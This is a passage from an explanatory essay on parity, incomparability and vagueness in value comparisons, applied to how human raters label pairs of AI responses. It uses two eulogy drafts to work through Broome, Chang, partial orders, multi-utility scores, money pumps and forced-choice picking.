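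She also doubts Parfit's claim that very different things can never be exactly equal. Coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate taste very different, but you might enjoy them equally, just as Wang's shopper may be indifferent between two different baskets of fruit.

Hájek and Rabinowicz treat imprecise equality as the failure of the three ordinary relations. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) credit the two with adding structure that Parfit's notion lacked. All of them could agree on how A, A+ and B compare, so the dispute is over why they compare that way.

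### What depends on this for a response pair

A and B are both better than the cliché draft, but this doesn't show that they are on a par, because two things that are incomparable with each other can each be comparable with a third.

If A and B are on a par, however, *Hard Choices* would place them "in the same neighborhood" of value, so a lab that knew B was a good eulogy would have reason to think A was a good one too. Incomparability doesn't support that inference. Under the no-trade-off rule, a draft with 10 for feeling and 0 for order is also incomparable with B, even if it would be useless at a funeral. On the jury analysis, a pair on a par also has a degree that a lab could try to estimate, such as two jurors in five. *Value Relations* distinguishes parity from incomparability, and Rabinowicz reserves "incomparable" for pairs that no permissible ranking orders at all, so a lab would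 have no votes to count for them.

Parity and incomparability may also call for different kinds of choice. *Hard Choices* holds that when options are equally good, we can rationally pick one arbitrarily. When they are incomparable, there is no overall conclusion for a choice to follow, and Chang says we merely "plump" for one, outside the reach of reason. When they are on a par, she thinks the choice stays within reason, because a person can commit herself to one of the options. It is harder to see what such a commitment would be for a rater choosing on behalf of a stranger.

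Whether the two eulogies are on a par or incomparable doesn't affect the truth of a forced-choice label, because "A is better" and "B is better" are both false either way. The distinction would matter only if raters could choose a label such as "comparable, but neither better nor equally good", which would be true only if the eulogies are on a par. "Neither is better, and they are not equally good" would be true in both cases.

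## Is it only vague which response is better?

If drafts A and B are on a par or incomparable, "A is better" and "B is better" are both false. John Broome instead thinks these claims are neither true nor false, because "better" is vague and A and B are a borderline case. In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) contrasts this view with the standard account, which comes from Raz. On that account, A is definitely not better than B, definitely not worse, and definitely not equally good.

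On most theories, vagueness is not a kind of ignorance. We could count every hair on a man's head and still find him a borderline case of "bald". Similarly, a rater could know everything about the eulogies and the funeral, and the meaning of "better" might still not settle which eulogy is better.

### Broome's line-up

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares a line of options, each better than the next, with one fixed option outside the line. In one example, the line is of churches, from St Peter's in Rome down to a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey, and the fixed option is Stonehenge. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, which is more impressive than the chapel. For some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, he thinks there is no determinate answer to whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive.

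In the eulogy example, we can take B as the fixed option and the earlier series of repaired versions of A as the line. Each version has more repairs than the one below it, and the best is at the top. Philosophers disagree about how the versions in the middle compare with B.

| Version of A | "This version is better than B" | "B is better than this version" |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | True | False |
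| In the middle, if on a par or incomparable with B | False | False |
| In the middle, according to Broome | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Near the bottom | False | True |

It is tempting to combine the two accounts of the middle. Perhaps both claims are plainly false for most of these versions, but the edges of the middle zone are blurred, so that no single repair takes a draft from plainly not better than B to better than B. Broome argues that this is impossible, using what he calls the collapsing principle:

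if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y

Suppose a version of A lies in the blurred upper edge. It is false that B is better than this version, because that is false throughout the middle zone and above it. But it is not false that this version is better than B, since the edge is blurred. By the collapsing principle, this version is then better than B, which contradicts the assumption that it lies in a blurred edge.

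A zone where both claims are plainly false must therefore have sharp edges. Broome finds this hard to believe, because nobody could detect them. He concludes that there is no such zone and the whole middle is vague. His own view still has a sharp boundary between versions of which "better than B" is true and versions of which it is neither true nor false. He admits that this is paradoxical, but thinks it "the lesser of two evils".

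To defend the principle, Broome imagines naming a new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. The candidates are Exe and Wye. Suppose it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is greater. Then Exe should clearly get the suburb. Broome thinks this could not be so clear unless Exe were the greater Australian.

However, another explanation is that Exe is greater on some ways of understanding "greater" and Wye on none, so Exe is the safe choice. This can be a good reason to name the suburb after Exe even if it isn't true that Exe is greater.

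### Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

Carlson (2004) calls the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, and Luke Elson later persuaded Broome that it has exceptions. Broome describes Elson's example in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection. When choosing a holiday destination, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

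Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

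Broome accepts the counterexample but calls the preference highly contrived, and says he knows of no natural property that behaves this way. Labelling guidelines may provide some. Suppose a guideline has labellers judge eulogies only by whether they are suitable for reading aloud, with all suitable drafts counted as equally good and all unsuitable drafts as equally bad. It is then vague whether a borderline draft is better than a plainly unsuitable one or only equally good, as with France and Ireland.

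Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample about weight. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier. By the principle, the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so it must include some of the crown. But the same reasoning makes the original bronze and the crown together heavier than the statue, so the statue must leave some of the crown out. The statue would then include only part of the crown, which it clearly doesn't.

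Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, proposed a weaker principle that concludes only that x is either better than y or equally good. This fits both examples and still rules out a zone where all three ordinary relations plainly fail. But Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle. He now claims only that the original principle may hold in common cases, and that it therefore provides some evidence for his view. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, thinks vagueness may leave room for plain failures of ranking, and builds a model that contains both.

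The vagueness view does not depend on the collapsing principle, though. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson instead defends it by arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases.

### True on every way of making "better" precise

Broome uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluation to explain how a claim can be neither true nor false. We can make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways. For example, we could count a man as bald if he has fewer than 5,000 hairs, or fewer than 6,000. A claim is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false under every one, and neither otherwise.

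Each admissible weighting of feeling and order can be one way to make "better" precise for overall usefulness. The same five weightings and scores that represented the jury give the following results for the claims about the eulogies.

| Claim | 30% feeling | 40% | 45% | 60% | 70% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | False | False | False | True | True | Neither |
| B is better than A | True | True | True | False | False | Neither |
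| A and B are equally good | False | False | False | False | False | False |
| One is better, or they are equally good | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| A+ is better than A | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| A+ is better than B | False | False | True | True | True | Neither |

It is true that A is better, B is better, or they are equally good, but none of these three claims is true by itself. In the same way, if a man is borderline bald, "he is bald or he is not bald" is true wherever we draw the line, although neither half is true by itself.

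So completeness can hold for A and B even though no particular ranking of them is true, which leaves a rater who must pick the better draft with no correct choice. This result requires every acceptable way of making "better" precise to rank or tie every pair. Broome admits that logic alone doesn't guarantee this, but thinks it plausible because he has found no clear case of an ordinary comparative that definitely leaves some pairs neither ranked nor tied.

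The small-improvement argument fails on this view because no weighting makes all its premises true. Under each weighting in the table, one of the original drafts is better, contrary to premise 1. If we add a weighting of 50 per cent, A and B tie at 6, but A+ scores 6.5, so it is better than B, contrary to premise 3. The premises may seem true because we easily take "A+ is not better than B" to mean "A+ is not clearly better than B", which is true.

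Hájek and Rabinowicz could accept every score in the table and still disagree with Broome about what follows when the admissible weightings are split. They think the split makes it false that A is better, whereas Broome thinks it leaves the matter indeterminate. Broome finds the same choice in Amartya Sen's work on comparing social arrangements. Sen calls one arrangement better if it comes out ahead on every reasonable way of weighing different people's interests. But according to Broome, he does not say whether it is false or indeterminate that one arrangement is better when the weightings disagree.

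*Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* gives a further reason to prefer indeterminacy, using a version of the trades from A+ to B and then to A. Suppose a rater chooses B over A+ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday, so she ends up with A when she could have had A+. If B is on a par or incomparable with both, she never chose a worse draft over a better one, so it is hard to say where she went wrong.

On the vagueness view, she certainly made a mistake, because every weighting makes at least one of her choices wrong. The Monday choice is wrong if feeling gets 45, 60 or 70 per cent of the weight, and the Tuesday choice is wrong if it gets 30, 40 or 45 per cent. But neither choice is wrong on every weighting, so it isn't true of either that it was the mistake.

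But defenders of the jury model can also explain what went wrong, since no single juror would make both choices. Broome answers that a person may rationally change her preferences from one day to the next. That is reasonable for a person choosing how to live, but less so for a rater, who is supposed to apply the same guideline on both days.

### Can we settle the matter by stipulation?

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, from the same collection by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang argues that vagueness is the wrong explanation. We can settle a borderline case, such as whether Herbert is bald, by arbitrarily stipulating an answer. But if you can't decide between careers in investment banking and interior design, stipulating that banking is better still leaves open how the careers compare. Chang calls what remains unresolved a "resolutional remainder".

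Some defenders of vagueness explain the remainder psychologically. They say we stay uneasy about choosing a career because the choice is important and frightening, and because we know that sensible people would stipulate differently. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who must say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, and the teacher may feel no unease. But stipulating that Timmy's painting is more beautiful than Tommy's doesn't make it so, and so the remainder concerns the paintings rather than the teacher's state of mind.

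Perhaps vague words about value behave differently from words such as "bald", and stipulation never fully settles them. Chang thinks anyone who says this must explain the difference. She adds that if we make the word precise and still face the same question about value, vagueness has not explained why the case was hard.

Chang's argument shows that hard cases are not just about which words to use, but it is less clear that it refutes Broome. Stipulating that Herbert is bald only makes "bald" more precise, and that satisfies us because nothing else depended on the answer. With the eulogies, something does depend on it, because the daughter wants the more useful draft. Broome can agree that a stipulation doesn't tell her which draft that is, and add that there is no determinate fact for her to discover. Chang would say there is such a fact, namely that the drafts are on a par.

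Chang also rejects Broome's verdict on the Monday and Tuesday choices. She thinks people may rationally change direction in life even if they end up worse off than they could have been, for example by leaving design for a banking job that pays less than the one they first turned down. She thinks we would have too little freedom to shape our lives if every such change involved a mistake. This is a serious objection to Broome's account of careers, but it hardly applies to labelling, because a rater isn't shaping her own life when she chooses a stranger's eulogy.

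### Does the word "better" guarantee a ranking?

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend completeness without claiming that hard cases are vague. Their principle, Comparability, covers every comparative expression in ordinary language, including "funnier" and "more useful" as well as "better". They hold that if we can assess two things for some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. Requiring that we can assess both things excludes nonsensical questions such as whether the number five is bluer than a song.

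Their evidence comes from inferences that sound obviously valid:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better.
- Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so Kyle's is at least as good.

If the two papers were incomparable or on a par, each inference would have a true premise and a false conclusion. The inferences still sound valid with a made-up adjective, so they don't seem to depend on what we think about papers. Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation of why they sound valid is that Comparability is part of the logic of comparatives.

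Some phrases seem to break the rule. *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as "edifying and entertaining" as the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that this phrase makes two comparisons at once and is not a genuine comparative. Someone writing a guideline could make the same mistake by asking which draft is "more moving and orderly". Neither A nor B is both more moving and more orderly, but this doesn't show that neither is more useful.

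The best reply for a defender of parity is that we learn these patterns of inference from qualities such as length, weight and price, where they always work, and then apply them to value without noticing that they can fail. Chang explains the appeal of the Trichotomy Thesis in a similar way. The reply would also explain the made-up adjectives, since we would expect an unfamiliar word to follow the familiar pattern. Dorr and colleagues themselves accept that some arguments that appear valid are not. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and grant that anyone who rejects those conclusions may treat them as more reasons to reject Comparability.

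Broome's view fits the linguistic evidence more easily than parity does. On every weighting in the table, if A isn't as good as B, then B is better, so supervaluation preserves the inference. According to Dorr and colleagues, the linguist Ewan Klein proposed an account along these lines in 1980. On his account, "one is at least as clever as the other" is always true of two people, although for each person it may be neither true nor false that they are at least as clever as the other. This evidence gives some support to completeness, but it doesn't show that there is a correct answer for a rater forced to choose between A and B.

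### Vague guidelines

Dorr and colleagues quote a 1975 example from Hans Kamp in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. It may be unclear which of them is cleverer, because we have no rule for weighing these two signs of cleverness against each other.

A guideline to choose the "more helpful" response may be vague for the same reason. Its author may have had both feeling and structure in mind without deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. It may then be indeterminate whether A or B is more helpful in the guideline's sense, even if one of them would in fact be more useful to the daughter.

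The author can remove this vagueness by adding a sentence to the guideline. If she writes that order counts twice as much as feeling, B gets 20 on the earlier scores and A gets 16. B is then more helpful in the guideline's sense, and a rater who chooses B is correct by it.

Chang's stipulation test helps to show whether anything else was unsettled. Suppose a guideline asks for the "shorter" draft, and one draft has fewer words while the other has fewer sentences. Once the guideline's author says she means fewer words, it would be odd to ask which draft is really shorter. But after she says order counts double, we can still ask whether order really matters twice as much as feeling in a eulogy. The daughter might say it doesn't, and she would be disagreeing with the author about eulogies rather than about the word "helpful".

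That remaining question is about value, and philosophers give the same range of answers as before. It may have an answer that nobody knows, it may be indeterminate, as Broome thinks, or the drafts may be on a par or incomparable. We can't infer from the guideline's vagueness which of these is right, since an author can leave a word vague whatever the truth about value. Removing the vagueness wouldn't settle it either, because a precise weighting can still misrepresent what would be useful to the daughter.

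## How does a partial order represent pairs it cannot rank?

Defenders of parity, incomparability and vagueness disagree about how drafts A and B relate, but they can all use a ranking that puts A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both. Mathematicians build such a ranking from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≥. Any two responses x and y then fall into one of four cases.

| Is x ≥ y? | Is y ≥ x? | Result |
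|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x is better |
| No | Yes | y is better |
| Yes | Yes | x and y are equally good |
| No | No | x and y are unranked |

Two rules keep the ranking consistent. Every response is at least as good as itself, and ≥ is transitive. A third rule, completeness, would forbid pairs in which neither response is at least as good as the other. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi calls a relation that obeys the first two rules a preorder, and keeps the name "partial order" for preorders in which two different items are never equally good. The difference rarely matters, because we can group equally good responses into single entries, and these entries form a partial order.

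The two rules are enough to prove the step that the small-improvement test relies on. Suppose that A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A. Then A+ ≥ A and A ≥ B, so A+ ≥ B. If B ≥ A+ were also true, then A ≥ B and B ≥ A+ would give A ≥ A+, which contradicts A+ being better than A. So A+ is better than B.

### Several scores instead of one

A single score can respect a partial order, but it cannot reproduce one. Szpilrajn proved that we can always extend a partial order to a complete ranking that keeps every verdict already in it. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) concludes from this that at least one utility function can represent any incomplete preference. For the three eulogies there are three such rankings without ties, best draft first:

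- A+, A, B
- A+, B, A
- B, A+, A

All three put A+ above A, as they should. Each also gives B a definite place, which the partial order does not. Someone who saw only one of these lists could not tell which comparisons came from the partial order and which the extension added.

She could recover the original partial order from all three lists by keeping only the verdicts on which they agree. The first and last lists would be enough, because they agree only that A+ is better than A. Bianconi calls the smallest number of complete rankings that recover a partial order its dimension, which is two in this case. For larger orders, even checking whether three rankings are enough is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is always fast.

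Decision theorists apply the same idea to scores. A multi-utility representation is a set U of scoring functions such that

x ≥ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

x is better than y if every function in the set scores x at least as high as y and at least one scores it higher. If some functions score x higher and others score y higher, like the jurors in the earlier model, the pair is unranked.

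To see how this works for the eulogies, we can keep A's scores of 8 for feeling and 4 for order, and B's scores of 4 and 8. This time the repair that produces A+ is smaller and raises the score for order only to 4.5. If w is the weight on feeling, a draft's total is

u(x) = w × feeling + (1 − w) × order

If the criterion permits only a weight of 0.5, A and B tie at 6 and A+ beats B with 6.25. Suppose instead that it permits any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The table also includes a thorough redraft of A that scores 8 for feeling and 6 for order.

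| Draft | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| A+ (8, 4.5) | 5.9 | 6.25 | 6.6 |
| B (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Redraft (8, 6) | 6.8 | 7 | 7.2 |

Draft A beats B only if feeling gets more than 0.5 of the weight, and A+ beats B only if it gets more than about 0.467. Some admissible weights lie on each side of these thresholds, so both pairs are unranked. The redraft beats B at any weight above a third, which includes every admissible weight, so it is better than B. We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the gap between two drafts' totals changes at a constant rate as w changes. If a draft has the higher total at both 0.4 and 0.6, it also has the higher total everywhere in between.

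The width of the range determines how much a draft has to improve. To beat B while keeping its 8 for feeling, A has to reach the following scores for order.

| Admissible weights on feeling | Order score A needs to beat B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Anything above 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | About 5.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | About 6.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 8 |

With the wider range of 30 to 70 per cent used for the jury, the redraft would still have been unranked against B. The number of unranked pairs depends on how unsure a guideline's author is about how much feeling matters, so she needs to say how unsure she is as well as that some pairs are unranked.

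This example derives a ranking from scores, but the main theorems derive a set of scores from a ranking with gaps. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but held for any preference order defined by finitely many linear functions.

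Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, studied preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. (A language model that samples its answers gives the user a lottery over responses.) They proved that if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions represents them, and this set is unique in a well-defined sense. The theorem also requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of responses can meet. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, studied rankings without lotteries and found that the conditions for a multi-utility representation are surprisingly weak, unless the set of functions has to be finite.

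So a lab that gives up completeness can still use scores, but it needs several scoring functions. The theorems do not specify which functions to use, and the functions need not correspond to anything a rater thinks about.

### Why Pareto dominance ranks too little

If nobody can say which weights are admissible, one option is to admit them all. One response then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every merit and better on at least one. This rule, called Pareto dominance, extends the earlier rule against trading feeling for order to any list of merits.

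Pareto dominance leaves some easy comparisons unranked. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. One answer is excellent but has a typo, so it scores 10 for content and 9 for spelling. The other is useless but spelled perfectly, so it scores 0 and 10. Neither dominates the other. The useless answer gets the higher total only if spelling has more than 10/11 of the weight. No sensible guideline would weight spelling that heavily, but Pareto dominance treats that weighting the same as any other. Wang gives a more extreme example, the easy choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where neither option dominates the other if eating cake is one of the objectives.

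The problem grows with the number of criteria. If two responses are equally likely to come out ahead on each criterion, and the criteria are independent, one response dominates the other in half of all pairs when there are two criteria. This falls to one pair in 16 with five criteria and one in 512 with ten. A lab with a long list of criteria could therefore rank almost no pairs by dominance alone.

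Wang also points out that Pareto dominance can't distinguish unranked pairs from ties. Neither of his baskets of apples and oranges dominates the other, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Similarly, neither A nor B dominates the other, whether 0.5 is the only admissible weight, which makes them equally good, or the admissible weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves them unranked.

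Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. Such agents either add up their objectives with fixed weights, which ranks or ties every pair, or look for options that no other option dominates. A restricted range of weights lies between these methods. It separates ties from unranked pairs, and it also ranks the answer with the typo above the useless one. Wang's argument therefore does not rule out a system that uses such a range, though someone still has to supply a defensible one.

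Pareto dominance can narrow the options before anyone decides how to weigh the criteria against each other. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel and recorded each rule's effect on outcomes including deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They used dominance to identify rules that were no better than some alternative on any outcome and worse on at least one, then left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. A lab could discard dominated responses in the same way and use human judgement for the rest.

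### A compromise that is never best

A partial order compares responses only two at a time, so it can fail to show that a response unranked against each of two others is never the best of the three. For example, a compromise draft, C, might score 5.8 for both feeling and order, which gives it a total of 5.8 at every weight. C's total is higher than A's at a weight of 0.4 and lower at 0.6, and the reverse is true for B, so C is unranked against both. But at every weight at least one of A and B has a total of 6 or more, so C is never the best of the three.

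*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two rules for choosing when there are several utility functions. One rule discards an option only if another option dominates it across those functions. This rule keeps all three eulogies. The other keeps an option only if at least one of the functions ranks it first, so it discards C.

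The stricter rule makes sense if the daughter will read out one eulogy and each admissible weighting is a possible account of what would be most useful to her, because C is never the best draft on any of these accounts. But the rule doesn't account for worst cases. C's total never falls below 5.8, while A's and B's can each fall to 5.6, so a cautious lab might prefer C. The partial order alone cannot settle this, because it shows only that the three drafts are unranked against each other.

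### One blurred scale or two real merits?

A rater may also leave a pair unranked because she can't detect small differences, even on a single scale. In an example from Duncan Luce, a person can't taste the difference between cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar, but she can when the amounts differ enough.

The simplest model of a ranking with unranked pairs gives each response one score, and counts a response as better only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. The resulting ranking is a semiorder. Candeal, Induráin and Zudaire explain that we can also picture the responses as intervals of equal length on a line. One response is better than another if its whole interval lies higher. If the intervals can have different lengths, the ranking is an interval order. A long interval might represent a draft whose usefulness is hard to judge.

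The small-improvement test gives the same result for this kind of blur as for a trade-off. Suppose A scores 6 for usefulness, B scores 6.6 and A+ scores 7.2, and the rater notices only differences of more than one point. She can see that A+ is better than A, but she can't separate B from either of them. She therefore makes the same three judgements as before, even though B is better than A. Benavoli and colleagues count a case as proper incomparability if it comes from several utility functions, but not if it comes from a limited ability to tell two scores apart.

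Improving both drafts gives a better test. In any interval order, the following rule holds:

if A+ > A and B+ > B, then A+ > B or B+ > A

This follows from comparing the bottom ends of the intervals for A+ and B+. The bottom of A+ lies above the whole of A, and the bottom of B+ lies above the whole of B. If the bottom of A+ is at least as high as the bottom of B+, then A+ also lies above the whole of B, so A+ beats B. Otherwise the bottom of B+ is higher, so B+ lies above the whole of A and beats A.

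The eulogies break this rule. Let B+ be draft B with one warmer sentence, so that it scores 4.5 for feeling and 8 for order. B+ beats B at every admissible weight, but it beats A only if feeling gets less than about 0.533 of the weight. Similarly, A+ beats B only if feeling gets more than about 0.467. So neither A+ and B nor B+ and A can be ranked. We can't produce this pattern by arranging intervals on one line, whatever their lengths.

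A lab could therefore improve each draft and ask whether either improved version beats the other draft's original. If it can only improve A, it can do so twice, producing A+ and then A++ with an order score of 5. This is a weaker test for a trade-off, because it rules out a uniform blur but not an unusually long interval for B.

| Judgements | What they rule out |
|---|---|
| A+ beats A, and B is unranked against both | A and B are exactly tied |
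| A++ beats A+, A+ beats A, and B is unranked against all three | One scale with the same blur for every response |
| A+ beats A and B+ beats B, but A+ does not beat B and B+ does not beat A | One scale, even if the blur differs from response to response |

Even the test in the last row is not conclusive, because it assumes that the blur belongs to each response rather than to each pair. A and A+ are easy to compare because they differ by only one sentence, whereas A and B differ almost everywhere. Suppose A and B both score 6 on a single scale, and A+ and B+ both score 6.25. A rater who notices a difference of 0.1 between nearly identical drafts, but only differences of more than one point between very different ones, will give exactly the judgements in the last row.

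If the threshold can vary freely between pairs, a single score per response can represent any partial order over a finite set of responses. We take any complete ranking that extends the partial order and give higher scores to responses in higher places. We then set the threshold at zero for every pair the partial order ranks, and above the largest score difference for every pair it leaves unranked. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006) survey similar threshold representations for relations ranging from complete orders to those that only have to be free of cycles.

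Incomparability can also look like noise. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two utility functions and weighs them slightly differently each time she chooses. An observer who assumes she has only one will see the variation in her choices as ordinary noise that is larger for some pairs than for others.

A lab could check whether raters notice small differences between very different texts by showing them two eulogies that tell completely different stories but have the same strengths, such as two moving drafts that both ramble. If a small repair to one makes raters prefer it to the other, they can notice such differences. Their failure to rank A+ above B would then need another explanation, most obviously a real trade-off between feeling and order.

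### Can someone exploit the gaps?

The earlier money pump, from A+ to B and then to A, is also the standard objection to incomplete preferences. If a trader leads the daughter through these swaps, her last draft is worse than her first at every admissible weight, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The trader could keep offering slightly worse versions of B and A in turn until she had a eulogy she would never have swapped A+ for directly. This can't happen to someone with complete and transitive preferences who accepts only trades that leave her at least as well off.

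A common reply is to add a rule against accepting an option worse than one you have already given up. Once the daughter has swapped A+ for B, she refuses A, because A is worse than A+. She may still accept the redraft, which is better than both A+ and B. She can follow this rule without exact weights, and she can never end up with a draft worse than one she gave up.

The drawback of this rule is that her choices depend on her past. If two daughters both have B and are offered A, the one who used to have A+ must refuse, while the one who never had it may accept, although both are choosing between the same two drafts. The rule never makes her keep a worse draft in place of a better one. It only settles choices that the merits of the drafts leave open. A critic will say that drafts she no longer has are irrelevant to which of the remaining ones she should read at the funeral, but it is hard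 to see what reason she ignores by following the rule.

She could also avoid the loss by choosing one admissible weighting and keeping to it. With a weight of 0.6 on feeling, she would keep A+ from the start, and with 0.4 she would accept B and then refuse A. Either way, she would act as if her preferences were complete. But both weightings avoid the loss while ranking A and B in opposite orders, so the money pump is a reason to be consistent but doesn't show that either draft is better.

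The same sequence could happen when a lab edits a response in stages. If the lab keeps each revision unless it is worse than the version just before, it can move from A+ to B and then to A. To follow the rule, it would have to compare each revision with every version it has discarded. This is easy if one person makes all the comparisons, but if different raters see different pairs, none of them can notice that A is worse than A+, so the lab needs to keep track of the earlier versions itself.

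### Parity and incomparability look the same

In a partial order, a pair is unranked if ≥ holds in neither direction. Drafts A and B meet this condition whether they are on a par or incomparable, and we could not tell which from ≥ alone, even if we knew where it held among all possible eulogies. Broome can use the same ranking by reading ≥ as "definitely at least as good as", so the ranking also leaves open whether "A is better than B" is false or indeterminate.

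A multi-utility representation does not distinguish incomparable pairs from pairs that are on a par. Each of its scoring functions ranks or ties every pair, and Rabinowicz reserves "incomparable" for pairs that no permissible ranking ranks or ties. If the scoring functions are permissible rankings, every unranked pair is therefore on a par.

But a set of scoring functions can reproduce a ranking without being the reason for it. A and B are incomparable under the rule against trading feeling for order, and the set of all weights from 0 to 1 reproduces the rule's results exactly. Half of those weights favour A and half favour B, but this is not evidence that the drafts are on a par, because the rule forbids using any of these weights to compare them.

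## What does a forced choice record when neither response is better?

Suppose neither draft A nor draft B is better, but the interface makes the rater choose, and she chooses A. The label falsely marks A as better, so what a lab can learn from it depends on why she chose A.

Wang gives an example of a holiday choice that can be read in three ways. He could go to Barcelona for Gaudí's architecture or to Lisbon because it is cheaper, and he goes to Lisbon. He may prefer Lisbon, he may have been unable to rank the cities and picked Lisbon arbitrarily, or he may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. Someone who saw only his booking could not tell which had happened, so Wang concludes that an AI trained on such choices can't reliably learn what he values.

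The same readings apply to the rater, and they support different predictions. If she prefers A because she thinks warmth matters most in a eulogy, she will probably favour the warmer draft in the next pair too. If she took A arbitrarily, we can't infer from her choice how she weighs warmth against order. If she formed a preference by deliberating, she may stick to it, but an equally careful rater might have formed the opposite one. In all three cases, training raises A's score relative to B's.

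When neither response is better, people have several ways of choosing, and some of them bias the labels in one direction. If the choices were like coin tosses, the errors would do little harm because they would roughly cancel out in a large dataset.

### Picking

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser introduced the distinction between picking and choosing in their 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing*. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, by which we choose when differences in our preferences determine which option we take, and pick when we are indifferent. The standard example is a shopper facing identical soup cans, who has a reason to take a can but no reason to prefer any particular one.

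Unlike the soup cans, the eulogies give the rater a different reason to take each one, since A is moving and B is well organised. Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking* covers such cases with a broader account, in which people pick whenever their reasons don't single out one option. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) similarly describes hard cases in which there are reasons for every option, but weighing them against each other doesn't settle the choice. In this broader sense, a rater picks whenever she takes one response without a reason to prefer it to the other, whether the two are tied or unranked. Chang's "plumping" between incomparable options would also count as picking.

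According to Stone, someone who picks falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. He distinguishes this from tossing a coin. A fair coin gives each draft an even chance, but picking may skew the data towards one kind of draft. A shopper who takes the nearest can will take the same one every time she stands in the same spot, and a rater may similarly tend to take the draft on the left, or the longer one.

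A lab can cancel out raters' habit of picking the left-hand draft by randomising which draft appears on the left. Randomising doesn't cancel out a habit of picking the longer draft, because a draft's length doesn't depend on its position. If many raters share that habit, the reward model will learn to favour length from pairs in which nobody thought length made a response better.

A rater can pick without being careless. Ullmann-Margalit argues that picking is pervasive, and that life in commercialised societies would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. Wang thinks picking is entirely appropriate between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for Sartre's student, whose decision matters much more. A rater with a long queue of pairs is more like a shopper than like Sartre's student. Extra time won't help her if neither eulogy is better, but her pick still goes into the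 dataset as an ordinary label.

### A fresh weight for every choice

A rater can also settle a trade-off without sensing that she is choosing arbitrarily, by weighing feeling against order slightly differently each time. In their earlier model, Benavoli and colleagues assume that she draws a new weight for every forced choice, and they calculate how often she will choose each response.

Let f be one draft's lead over the other in feeling, and g its lead in order, where a negative lead means that it is behind. If w is the weight on feeling, the gap between the two drafts' totals is

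gap = w × f + (1 − w) × g = g + w × (f − g)

The rater chooses the first draft whenever this gap is above zero. Suppose the weights she draws have an average of t and a standard deviation of τ. The gap then has an average of t × f + (1 − t) × g. Because w is multiplied by (f − g), the gap has a standard deviation of τ × |f − g|. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, this gives

P(first draft chosen) ≈ Φ( (t × f + (1 − t) × g) / (τ × |f − g|) )

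Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so Φ(0) is one half. Benavoli and colleagues draw the weights from a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1 and is close to a bell curve when the weights vary little. A parameter s controls how much they vary, with τ² = t(1 − t)/s. If t is 0.5 and s is 100, then τ is 0.05, and about 95 per cent of the rater's weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the range the criterion permitted in the earlier example.

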